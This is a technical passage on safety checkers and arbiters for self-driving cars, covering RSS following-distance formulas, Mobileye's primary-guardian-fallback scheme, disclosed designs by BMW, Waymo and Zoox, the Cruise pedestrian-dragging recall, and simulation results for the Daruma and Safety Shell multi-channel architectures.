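Even a checker with a perfect world model needs a rule for deciding which trajectories are safe. The best-known rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They observed that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and allows for reasonable mistakes by others.

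The model formalises five rules of ordinary driving: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. The first rule leads to a minimum distance between a car and the vehicle ahead of it in the same direction:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

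Here vᵣ is the speed of the rear car and v_f is the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time of ρ and a maximum acceleration of a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, assuming the worst case, that it speeds up throughout its response time. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking as hard as the model allows.

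For illustration, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the front car at 8. The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 = 65.4 metres before it stops, and the front car covers 20²/16 = 25 metres. The minimum distance is the difference, 40.4 metres.

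RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap falls below this distance. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and a stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe. These rules prevent rear-end collisions under the model's assumptions, because the gap must become unsafe before the cars can collide, and the formula ensures that the rear car still has room to stop when the gap first becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer-checked proof to confirm this result for motion along the lane.

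The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than the model allows. If it brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car following at the minimum distance of 40.4 metres is 5 metres short of the room it needs. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 6.3 metres per second. A collision can also happen if the front car rolls backwards or hits something and stops almost at once. The guarantee also requires the rear car to brake as hard as the model assumes. If a wet road limits its braking to 3 metres per second squared, the minimum distance rises to 58.8 metres.

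The checker also depends on accurate measurements. If the front car's speed is 22 metres per second in the world model but actually 20, the formula gives 35.1 metres, more than 5 metres too short. If the front car is missing from the world model, the checker has nothing to apply the formula to.

If designers choose a more cautious setting and assume that the front car could stop instantly, the last term disappears and the minimum distance rises to 65.4 metres. On a busy road, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. Mobileye gives the example of a residential street with parked cars on both sides, where a child could ride out at any moment. Driving slowly enough to rule out every collision would block the street, so somebody has to decide how much risk is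 reasonable.

RSS also shows how designers can write rules that don't conflict. A car surrounded by traffic calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the lowest one. This works because the rules for following never require a car to speed up. A rule requiring a car to accelerate when another came up fast behind it could conflict with the need to brake for the vehicle in front, and the program would have to consider all the vehicles together.

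### Mobileye's primary, guardian and fallback

RSS assumes that the car has correctly located the road and the other vehicles, and Mobileye uses several sensors to make that more likely. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the car must brake hard, a camera, a radar and a lidar can vote. If the car brakes whenever any one of them reports yes, it makes about three times as many needless stops as with a single sensor, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond* (2025). Requiring two of the three to agree avoids most of these stops, and the car still brakes when one sensor misses the danger.

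A majority vote doesn't work for questions such as where the lane runs, because three systems can give three different answers. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a scheme called primary, guardian and fallback, or PGF. The primary and the fallback each produce an answer, and the guardian only checks whether the primary's answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if it is valid and the fallback's answer otherwise.

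Mobileye applies the same scheme to whole trajectories. The fallback is then a second self-driving system rather than a program that only stops the car, so the car may be able to continue its journey after the guardian rejects the primary's trajectory. For a yes-or-no question, PGF gives the same result as a majority vote. For example, if the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback, the car follows the camera when the radar agrees with it. When they disagree, the car follows the lidar, whose answer must match one of theirs.

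The table covers all eight combinations of working and failing parts. A failing primary or fallback produces an unsafe output, while a failing guardian misclassifies the primary.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Answer the car uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | primary's | safe |
| fails | works | works | fallback's | safe |
| works | fails | works | fallback's | safe, but a needless switch |
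| works | works | fails | primary's | safe |
| fails | fails | works | primary's | unsafe |
| fails | works | fails | fallback's | unsafe |
| works | fails | fails | fallback's | unsafe |
| fails | fails | fails | primary's | unsafe |

The scheme tolerates any single failure but no pair of failures. If the primary and the guardian both fail, the guardian approves the primary's bad answer even though the fallback has a good one. If the guardian and the fallback both fail, the guardian rejects the primary's good answer in favour of the fallback's bad one. If the primary and the fallback both fail, the guardian works correctly, but neither answer is safe.

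A broken guardian that approves everything is still right whenever the primary works, and the car then stays safe even if the fallback is faulty. However, nothing in the car's driving would reveal the breakdown until the primary also failed. A guardian that rejects everything leaves the fallback in permanent control, which is easier to notice. Engineers therefore need to know which way a guardian tends to fail as well as how often.

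If each part fails with a small probability ε and the failures are independent, the whole system fails with a probability of about 3ε². Mobileye tries to make failures independent by building one perception system from cameras alone and another from radar and lidar. It then multiplies their probabilities of missing an object to get the probability that both miss it. That calculation is wrong if the two systems tend to miss the same objects, as with the half-hidden pedestrians discussed earlier.

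In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and also to eliminate unreasonable risk. They want developers to state openly where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. For RSS, this would include stating the braking rates and response times used in the formula.

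### What companies disclose about their own designs

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 lets a driver look away from the road until the car prompts them to take over. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a switching rule for this system. A comfort channel takes account of safety limits calculated from all the sensors together, and the system also calculates separate limits from individual sensor channels. If the car's current state violates two or more of these separate limits, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

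This rule allows some predictions about the whole car. If only one sensor channel reports an object that isn't there, the car won't switch to the fallback. It also won't switch if only one sensor channel detects a real object, so safety then depends on the comfort channel. Predicting exactly when the car will switch would also require knowing the formulas behind the limits and the errors of each sensor.

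NVIDIA has disclosed less about DRIVE AV, the two-stack software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says that the classical stack keeps the vehicle within defined safety limits. Huang's "policy and safety evaluator" sits between the two stacks. He says that the learned model drives when the evaluator is confident that the model can handle the situation, and that the classical stack drives otherwise. NVIDIA has not published how the evaluator measures confidence, what threshold it uses or how control returns to the learned model.

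Waymo says its checker, the validation layer, tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. Waymo also says the layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In this design, engineers can usually verify the checker more easily than the driver program, but Waymo gives up part of that advantage because its checker is partly learned.

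It is also unclear how independent Waymo's checker is. In Waymo's earlier description of the system, the component that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so at least some of the information used for checking comes from the model under test. The checker may have other sources, but Waymo hasn't said whether it has its own perception software. The company hasn't published the checker's thresholds or explained what the car does when the checker rejects a trajectory.

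Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a more clearly separate checker, a collision-checking layer that uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene (Zoox, 2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that this layer can veto a planned trajectory. According to a September job advertisement, Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), the layer processes raw sensor data with a mixture of geometric algorithms and deep learning, looks for near-collisions along the intended path, and has little computing power available.

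Separate perception software should catch some objects that the main system misses. But the advertisement refers to the vehicle's sensor suite and mentions no separate sensors for the checker, so dirt or heavy rain could affect both systems at once. King, Packer and colleagues patented a secondary system for Zoox that validates the primary system and can also control the vehicle to avoid a collision (*Collision avoidance system with trajectory validation*, 2021). A patent doesn't show what the company put into its cars, and Zoox hasn't published the conditions for a veto or the rate of false alarms. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Zoox's safety framework reflects the company's own method and assumptions, not an independent certification.

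### When the checker or the fallback makes things worse

A checker can cause an accident by braking for something that isn't there. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second falsely detects a stationary object 25 metres ahead. To stop in time, it has to brake at 20² / (2 × 25) = 8 metres per second squared, which is an emergency stop. If a human driver is following 20 metres behind at the same speed and takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car travels 30 metres before it starts braking, so it will hit the first even if it brakes just as hard. In this case the car would have been safer without the checker and the fallback, even though both followed their rules.

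False alarms can matter even if they are rare per check. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million produces a separate false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Designers can make the checker less sensitive, but it will then miss more real dangers. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the danger also reduces false alarms, but it has the same drawback as BMW's rule.

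The fallback can also be the wrong manoeuvre. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and then tried to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres per hour, before it stopped again.

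Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition and is often sensible after a minor bump on the side of the car. It was dangerous here because the software had the wrong information about the collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the pedestrian's legs stayed visible to one of the car's side cameras but the software failed to classify or track her correctly after the impact. A checker that shared this world model would have compared the pull-over path with the known objects and found no obstacle.

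California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stationary after a similar collision. But no single response suits every collision. A car stopped on a railway crossing, for example, may need to move.

Guidehouse Insights' *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such* argues for fixed rules that limit the harm when a learned system makes a mistake. One rule would make the software keep tracking a person who has gone out of view, so a car would stay stopped until it had accounted for everyone last seen close to it. The rule would also delay a car after a false detection, because the software would be trying to account for a person who was never there.

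*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a similar, later hazard in Zoox vehicles. It covers vehicles that are stationary, moving at less than 0.5 metres per second or about to set off. In rare cases, such a vehicle could start moving while no longer detecting a person lying right beside it. Zoox saw no such risk at higher speeds, partly because a separate system detects impacts and alerts remote staff. Those staff may recognise what the software has missed, but they can prevent further injury only if the system detects the impact and the car stays still until they have looked.

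## Choosing between several complete driving systems

In most driver-and-checker designs, only one program can take the car to its destination, so rejecting its trajectory often ends the journey. If a car has two or three complete channels, the arbiter can switch to a different channel when one channel's plan looks dangerous, and the car can keep going. But the arbiter has to pick a channel without knowing what is really on the road.

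### Why a majority vote fails

Aircraft makers often install three redundant computers and take a majority vote. This works well when the computers run the same program on the same data, because working computers then give identical outputs and any difference indicates a fault. But channels that are deliberately designed to differ give different outputs even when all of them work correctly. Engineers call this replica indeterminism, and Fu and colleagues give it as the reason a conventional majority vote doesn't suit such channels.

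The problem arises even with a single measurement. Suppose three channels put the car ahead at 30.8, 31.2 and 31.9 metres. No two figures match, so the arbiter needs a tolerance. If it treats figures within half a metre of each other as equal, it rejects the third channel's figure over an ordinary measurement error. A wider tolerance prevents that but also accepts larger errors.

The arbiter could take the median, or middle value, for a distance, but medians can fail for whole plans just as averages do. Suppose two channels plan to pass an obstacle at 10 metres per second, one 2 metres to the left and the other 2 metres to the right, while a third plans to stay in the middle and stop. The median position is the middle and the median speed is 10 metres per second, so a plan assembled from the medians drives the car into the obstacle.

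Voting on complete plans avoids such mixtures, but the majority can be wrong. If two channels miss a child and the third detects it, the vote discards the only correct world model. The vote can fail even when most channels detect the child, as in the scene where two channels did but only one of them planned to stop.

Sometimes there is no stable majority. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry. Channel 1's world model shows a clear road, but channel 2's contains an oncoming car, so channel 2 ranks overtaking last. Channel 3 predicts that the lorry is about to reverse, so it ranks stopping well back first and staying close behind the lorry last.

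| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | Overtake | Follow | Stop |
| Channel 2 | Follow | Stop | Overtake |
| Channel 3 | Stop | Overtake | Follow |

Two of the three channels rank overtaking above following, two rank following above stopping, and two rank stopping above overtaking. These majority preferences form a cycle, which voting theorists call Condorcet's paradox. If the arbiter compares overtaking with following and then compares the winner with stopping, the car stops. If it starts with following and stopping, the car overtakes, and if it starts with stopping and overtaking, the car follows the lorry. The order of the comparisons therefore determines whether the car pulls out towards an oncoming vehicle that only channel 2 has detected, yet none of the channels' specifications would mention that order.

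### What interrupts test drives

Identical channels would be easier to compare, but they protect mainly against faults, and faults seem to be the smaller problem. Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. A disengagement occurs when a test vehicle leaves self-driving mode, often because the human driver takes over. According to Hanselaar and colleagues, functional insufficiencies caused 69% of these disengagements and faults caused 14%. Most of the rest were either reported too vaguely to classify or were correct handovers at the limits of what the system was designed for.

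The ratio is approximate, because companies describe disengagements in their own words and some give far more detail than others. It also counts every disengagement equally, whether or not a crash was close. To see more of what had gone wrong, Fu and colleagues watched just over 10 hours of road tests, in 32 videos, and compared the road with the world model on the car's display. They found 71 situations in which the system's output was wrong. They judged that 62 of these could have become hazardous if the driver hadn't intervened or other road users had behaved differently.

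Some of the videos came from the companies, which may have picked favourable drives, and others came from independent users. Neither source gives a reliable rate of errors per hour, but the videos show which kinds of error occur. Most errors involved the world model or the motion plan, and the mix differed from one company to the next. This suggested to Fu and colleagues that one company's system would sometimes fail when another's would not, and that a car carrying both could switch between them.

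### Nine checks for three channels

In the Daruma design, each channel gives the arbiter its world model as well as its planned trajectory, and a cross-checking program tests every trajectory against every world model. This takes n² checks for n channels, so three channels need nine and four need 16.

A channel that has missed a child will detect no problem with its own plan, but the plan will fail when the program tests it against a world model that contains the child. A plan to stop passes against all three models, at least if nobody is close behind. The channels don't have to agree for this to work. If one plans to steer left of an obstacle and another plans to steer right, each plan can pass all three checks, and the arbiter doesn't need to intervene.

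The checks can also cover traffic rules. Suppose one channel plans to stop and another plans to accelerate along an empty road. The second plan would get the car to its destination sooner without a collision. But if the first channel reports a red light, the program can treat driving through it as a risk and lower the second channel's score.

Daruma combines the results with other evidence, such as how similar the world models are, which channel the designers prefer for this type of road, and whether any component has reported a fault. It then gives each channel a single safety score, which the arbiter weighs along with comfort and efficiency. Fu and colleagues don't specify the formula, which could be a decision tree, a weighted sum or a plain yes or no. Two cars built to this design could therefore make different choices from the same nine results.

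To test the idea, Fu and colleagues ran three existing driving systems in a simulator: Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu; a parking version of the open-source Autoware.Auto; and openpilot, driver-assistance software for motorways. A script, not any of the three systems, drove the car straight through a junction with a fixed throttle setting, and each system processed the same scenes in a separate run. Ten scenes had random crossing traffic, and in an eleventh a vehicle ahead turned left. The weather was clear and every traffic light was green.

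The three systems produced 42 wrong outputs.

| Error | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object (nothing there) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, direction or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong type of object | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong predicted path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drivable area | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong position of the car itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 24 |

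These totals can't be used to rank the systems, because only Apollo was designed for city streets. Apollo was also the only one that displayed its predictions of other road users, so nobody could have recorded a wrong prediction by the other two.

Apollo was the most capable of the three systems, but it detected a fast cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto had tracked the cyclist from the edge of the junction. In another scene, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle ahead, which could have caused needless braking, while Autoware.Auto estimated it correctly. Fu and colleagues also report that in a third scene Apollo wrongly predicted that an oncoming truck would cross the car's path. This is weaker evidence because the other systems displayed no predictions to compare.

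The cyclist case shows that a weaker channel can succeed where a stronger one fails. But an arbiter may not have been able to use Autoware.Auto's detection, because the only sign of Apollo's failure was that Autoware.Auto reported an object and Apollo did not. The two channels disagree in the same way when Autoware.Auto reports a ghost object. A script drove the car, so the experiment involved no switching and couldn't measure how often an arbiter would choose correctly.

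### How the Safety Shell decides

Hanselaar and colleagues' Safety Shell is an algorithm for this kind of cross-checking. Its main idea is that the arbiter can delay responding to a predicted danger while the car still has time to brake, because the current channel may correct its plan or the danger may turn out to be a false alarm. The algorithm measures how much time is left and compares it with a limit the designers set for each alternative channel.

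It starts by computing the risk of each trajectory at each future moment t, according to each world model:

R(t) = P₁(t)S₁(t) + P₂(t)S₂(t) + …

Here P is the probability of an adverse event, such as a collision, and S is its severity. The algorithm estimates P from quantities such as the time to collision and the gap to the nearest object. For a collision with a person or a vehicle, S rises from 1 to 2 with impact speed. A risk of 0.25 or more counts as unreasonable, so a single possible collision of this kind reaches the threshold at a probability between 12.5% and 25%, depending on its severity. Hanselaar and colleagues tuned the probability curves by hand and describe the 0.25 threshold as approximating the experimenter's own sense of unreasonable risk.

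The last safe intervention time, L, is how long the car can continue along a channel's trajectory before it must start an emergency manoeuvre to avoid unreasonable risk in every world model. In the published version, the manoeuvre is full braking along the planned path. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary object 60 metres away and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop, so it can travel another 35 metres before braking, and L is 1.75 seconds. L is infinite if no world model predicts an unreasonable risk, and zero if the car can no longer avoid one.

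Each channel also has a consideration time, C. The arbiter considers switching to a channel for safety reasons only when the current channel's L has fallen to that channel's C or below. Preferred channels have longer consideration times, so the arbiter considers them earlier. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest a starting value based on how hard the new channel should have to brake after taking over:

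C = (1/v) × (v²/(2a) − v²/(2A))

Here v is the car's speed, a is the braking the designers want from the new channel, and A is the braking in an emergency. The bracket is the extra distance the gentler stop needs, and dividing it by the speed gives how much earlier the arbiter must switch. At 20 metres per second, with emergency braking of 8 metres per second squared, the consideration time is about 1.6 seconds for a channel that should brake at 3.5 metres per second squared and about 1.0 second for one that may brake at 4.5.

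There is no formal rule for choosing the final values. In the simulations they were 1.8 seconds for channel 1, 1.5 for channel 2 and 1.0 for channel 3, at all speeds. With a fixed value, braking is less comfortable at higher speeds. By the formula, switching 1.5 seconds early lets a car travelling at 8 metres per second stop by braking at 2 metres per second squared, but a car travelling at 25 metres per second has to brake at about 4.1 metres per second squared.

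Every 0.1 seconds, the arbiter applies three rules in order:

1. If at least 2 seconds have passed since the last switch, and a more preferred channel has an L of at least 1.9 seconds, switch to it.
2. Otherwise, look for channels with an L of at least 1.9 seconds and a C no shorter than the current channel's L. If there are any, switch to the most preferred one.
3. Otherwise, keep the current channel, unless its L is 0.4 seconds or less. In that case, start the emergency manoeuvre.

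The 2-second wait in the first rule prevents needless switching for comfort. It doesn't apply to the second rule, where safety is at stake. Designers must therefore keep every consideration time below 1.9 seconds, or the arbiter could switch back and forth between two channels that both count as safe.

### The pedestrian test

In the scene where two channels disagree about how close a pedestrian is to the road, channel 2 is right and channel 1 places her too far away. Channel 1 plans to drive straight on. When the arbiter tests this plan against channel 2's world model, the risk becomes unreasonable 1.8 seconds ahead. The car can follow the plan for another 1.6 seconds before it has to brake hard.

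The arbiter keeps channel 1 at this point. Channel 1's L is below 1.9 seconds, so its plan no longer counts as sufficiently safe, but the arbiter considers channel 2 only once L has fallen to 1.5 seconds. Channel 1 could correct its world model in the meantime, but it does not. One step later, L is 1.5 seconds, channel 2 qualifies under the second rule, and the arbiter switches to it. The car continues without emergency braking.

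The timing of the switch depended on channel 2's consideration time, which is in neither channel's specification. If the designers had set it to 1.0 seconds without changing either channel's software, and L had kept falling by 0.1 per step, the switch would have come half a second later. At 25 metres per second, the car would have been 12.5 metres closer to the pedestrian, and channel 2 would have had to brake harder or steer more sharply.

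The delay also filters out brief false alarms. Suppose channel 2 reports a ghost object when L is 1.7 seconds. If the ghost is gone after two readings, the arbiter doesn't switch. If it lasts for a third, L reaches 1.5 seconds and the arbiter gives control to channel 2. With a longer consideration time, the arbiter would have responded earlier to the real pedestrian but also switched more often because of ghosts.

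The full algorithm can adjust the consideration times as the car drives. It divides a channel's original consideration time by 1 + ρg, where g is the number of recent readings in which that channel's L was below 1.9 seconds, and ρ is a constant the designers choose. With ρ at 0.1, three such readings would cut channel 1's consideration time from 1.8 seconds to 1.38, and channel 2 would become the preferred channel. Two identical cars could then respond differently to the same pedestrian because one had recently been through a difficult junction. Hanselaar and colleagues switched this adjustment off in their simulations because the scenes were too short for it to matter.

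### Results with one, two and three channels

Two-channel and three-channel versions of the Safety Shell were compared with four other designs. The first is a single channel with no check. The second pairs a driver program with a checker that has its own world model and triggers an emergency stop. The third plans only within the space that two world models both show as free. The fourth uses three world models but a single planner. If a plan breaks the RSS distance limits in any of the models, this design restricts the car to RSS-approved actions, such as braking.

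The tests used ten scenes, most of them run at 18 speeds from 8 to 25 metres per second. The insufficiencies included missed objects, wrong positions, wrong predictions, dangerous plans and ghosts (detections of objects that weren't there). A design counted as safe if the car avoided a collision, and as available if the car reached its goal in reasonable time. The table gives the results for missed objects and for a ghost pedestrian in the car's lane.

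| Design | One channel misses an object: collisions | Journeys completed | Two channels miss it: collisions | Journeys completed | Ghost in second channel: journeys completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | not affected |
| Driver and checker | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shared free space | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Three world models, one planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
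| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When only the first channel was affected, every design with a second world model avoided every collision, whatever the insufficiency, but not all of them could keep driving afterwards. The checker's fallback stopped the car permanently, while the Safety Shell could switch to a channel that had the object in its world model and could plan a way round it. The shared-free-space design did as well as the Safety Shell with missed and misplaced objects, but it couldn't continue after a dangerous plan because it has only one full planner.

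The ghost tests show the same difference. For a ghost pedestrian in the lane, the driver-and-checker and single-planner designs both made an unnecessary emergency stop, braking at 8 metres per second squared. The Safety Shell's peak braking averaged 0.2. Its rules allow the channel that reports the ghost to take over and drive round it, which is odd but safer than stopping abruptly in traffic.

The two-channel Safety Shell crashed in every run when both channels missed the same object, just like the single channel. It also crashed in every run when both channels put a pedestrian in the same wrong place. When both made the same wrong prediction about a merging vehicle, it crashed in 72% of runs, compared with 78% for the single channel, a difference of one run out of 18. The result was different only when both planners produced dangerous plans. The world models were still correct, so the cross-check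 found the danger and the emergency manoeuvre prevented a collision.

With three channels, the system avoided all of these collisions, but the experimenters had left the third channel unaffected. The result shows that the arbiter makes good use of a channel that detects the object, but leaves open whether a third channel would detect what the other two missed. If all three had shared the insufficiency, the arbiter would have had no detection to respond to.

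The third channel was limited to 50 kilometres per hour, since a carmaker might not pay for three equally good systems. The limit had little effect on the outcome. The three-channel version completed 94% of the journeys with the merging vehicle and failed only at the highest speed, where the slow channel couldn't reach the goal in time.

In other runs, the second channel detected the object only 0.1 to 1.1 seconds before the expected collision. The two-channel Safety Shell had fewer crashes than the driver-and-checker design because it could brake along the second channel's path, which already steered away from the object. This advantage depended partly on the scene, since the pedestrian overlapped only slightly with the car's path and slight steering was enough.

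All these percentages are shares of runs that the researchers designed, so they do not estimate how often such things happen on a road. Hanselaar and colleagues say that generalising from ten scenes to all driving would be a fallacy. Predictions were also more accurate in the simulation than they are in real driving. Unless the researchers had inserted an error, every world model accurately predicted the movements of all detected objects for up to 3 seconds. Real prediction errors would shift the last safe intervention times on which every switch depends.

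### Selecting a channel or combining them

The Safety Shell always selects a whole channel or the emergency manoeuvre. It never combines information from two channels into one plan, which is a disadvantage when each has information the other lacks. In the scene where one channel misses a pedestrian and the other misses a vehicle in the next lane, the two-channel Safety Shell had to brake hard before it could go round the pedestrian. The shared-free-space design planned around both from the start and passed them fairly comfortably.

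Combining also has drawbacks. If the planner may use only the space that both world models show as free, every ghost object in either model reduces that space, and the car drives more cautiously. The teams that build the two perception systems may also have to work closely together, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Selection lets a carmaker buy complete systems from different suppliers and keep them separate.

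Another option is to compare the world models directly and stop the car whenever they differ too much. This can reveal a problem before any plan becomes dangerous. However, different perception systems constantly disagree about things that don't matter, such as the exact outline of a parked car, so this method would stop the car far too often. Daruma and the Safety Shell avoid most of these unnecessary stops by checking whether a disagreement makes a planned path dangerous.

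Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises an industry review that favoured a simpler arrangement. A working group of The Autonomous, a network of companies and researchers that TTTech Auto started, judged designs from research papers and company publications on availability, reliability, scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the handling of functional insufficiencies. The designs it rated most suitable all combine a driver program, a checker and a fallback.

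This seems to conflict with the simulations, where the driver-and-checker design never finished a journey after an intervention. Much of the conflict comes from the fallback, which Hanselaar and colleagues limited to braking. With a fallback that can drive on, as in Mobileye's scheme, the design could finish many of the same journeys, and it needs fewer checks than a set of equal channels. The working group also valued simplicity, which the simulations didn't measure. Its criteria were qualitative, so the review contains no collision rates to compare with the table above. TTTech Auto promotes a design of this type, but the review's other conclusion, that making the subsystems sufficiently independent is a key challenge, applies to every multi-channel design.

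### Tests with existing driving software

In *Evaluation of the Safety Shell Architecture for Automated Driving* (2024), Hanselaar, Fu and colleagues tested the Safety Shell in a more realistic simulator, because the earlier tests had been limited and deterministic. They report that it was significantly safer than the individual channels it contained and kept driving more of the time.

A later experiment shows how much depends on the channels. In *Online Automotive Hazardous Scenario Identification*, Hanselaar, Venkatesha Prasad and Silvas (2025) ran Daruma in the driving simulator CARLA with two learned driving systems from research, LAV and Transfuser. They used the cross-checks to find hazardous situations and their likely causes for developers to correct. On six routes, the program identified 87% of the situations that the person running the simulation judged hazardous. It listed 125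 contributing issues, including 67 with motion planning and 49 with the world models. One finding was that Transfuser didn't detect pedestrians.

But the operator judged 48% of the hazards it reported to be unrealistic. LAV's world model was too cautious, and every trajectory had to pass a check against it. An arbiter relying on the same checks would get many of these false alarms. Fu and colleagues had warned that a poor channel can make the whole system worse. One way this can happen is that the channel's world model disqualifies the plans of better channels, even when the poor channel isn't driving the car.

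On a crowded street, this could leave the car stuck. Each plan may look dangerous in at least one world model, so the arbiter stops the car and then finds no plan safe enough to set off again. Hanselaar and colleagues recognise that this deadlock is possible and leave it to future work. They suggest giving less weight to objects whose existence is doubtful, either by comparing the channels automatically or by asking a remote operator once the car has stopped. The automatic comparison would bring back part of the problem with voting, because an object that only one channel reports may be a false detection or a real person the other two have missed.

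When every option is dangerous, the algorithm starts the emergency manoeuvre, even if one channel has a plan that would do less harm. Hanselaar and colleagues want a later version to choose the least harmful option, which would require an ethical framework for comparing harms to different people.

Adding channels doesn't help when all of them miss the same object. Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, used the same two driving systems in CARLA and recorded a scene in which neither detected a bicycle. Both world models showed free space where the bicycle was, so a plan to drive through that space would have passed all four checks.

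## How components that meet their specifications combine into a failure

Better perception software could correct the error when two driving systems both miss a bicycle, but a car can also crash when every component meets its specification. Feature interaction is the engineering term for behaviour that appears only when functions that work correctly on their own run together. Some interactions are useful, like the unplanned double lane change in the Karlsruhe simulation, but others break a safety requirement that the responsible function would have met on its own.

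### A guarantee and its condition

A component's guarantee usually applies only if the car carries out that component's commands. For example, an emergency-braking function may guarantee that the car will stop before an obstacle, provided the brakes follow the function's commands from the moment it issues them. The supplier tests the function on a track where nothing else controls the brakes, so the condition holds in every test and the supplier may never write it down.

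The guarantee assumes that the car always carries out the program's commands in full. In a car with an arbiter, the commands may be applied only some of the time, or only in part. The guarantee is then still true as a conditional statement, but nobody can use it to conclude anything about the vehicle.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with a stationary object 30 metres ahead. Its braking function slows the car at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 20² / (2 × 7) = 28.6 metres to stop and can do so in time, as guaranteed. Now suppose that every 0.1 seconds the arbiter chooses which program controls the car, and that it first chooses cruise control, which holds the speed. The car travels 2 metres before braking can begin, which leaves 28 metres for a stop that needs 28.6. It hits the object at 2.8 metres per second, or about 10 kilometres per hour, even though the braking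 function, cruise control and arbiter all followed their rules.

### Two safe commands that exceed the tyres' grip

An arbiter can also apply only part of a command, taking the braking from one function and the steering from another. This is risky because braking and steering share the grip of the same tyres.

Suppose the tyres can accelerate the car at no more than 7.8 m/s² in any horizontal direction. (This is a simplification, because real tyres grip differently in different directions.) One function avoids obstacles by braking at 7 m/s², and another by steering hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at 5 m/s². Both figures are below the limit, so each function passes its own tests on this road.

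The two accelerations are at right angles, so an arbiter that combines them requires √(7² + 5²) = 8.6 metres per second squared, which is more than the tyres can supply. The tyres start to slide, and the car may get neither the braking nor the steering that the functions requested. An engineer who reviewed either function alone would find nothing wrong with it.

The arbiter could keep the total at 7.8 by reducing one command or both.

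| Arbiter's policy | Braking (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) | Distance to stop from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking, remaining grip for steering | 7.0 | 3.4 | 28.6 m |
| Full steering, remaining grip for braking | 6.0 | 5.0 | 33.4 m |
| Both reduced in proportion | 6.3 | 4.5 | 31.5 m |

All three policies prevent the slide, but each gives at least one function less than that function's guarantee requires. With the object 30 metres ahead, only the first policy stops the car in time, and it takes away almost a third of the sideways acceleration that the steering function needs for its manoeuvre.

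### When the guarantees do combine

Several components' guarantees all hold if the arbiter's final command meets every component's condition. Suppose one function guarantees safety if the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared or harder, and another guarantees it if the car brakes at 5 or harder. Braking at 5 satisfies both. The RSS rules for following other cars combine in the same way, because the car can obey the lowest of several acceleration limits.

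The words "or harder" are essential here. If a third function guarantees that the vehicle behind won't hit the car as long as the car brakes at no more than 4, no command satisfies all three conditions, so the arbiter has to give up at least one guarantee.

A guarantee also survives if the arbiter hands over control in a state the guarantee covers and leaves the function in charge until it has finished. And functions can keep their guarantees if they affect unrelated things, such as the brakes and the indicator lights. Steering and braking are related even though they use different actuators, as the grip example shows.

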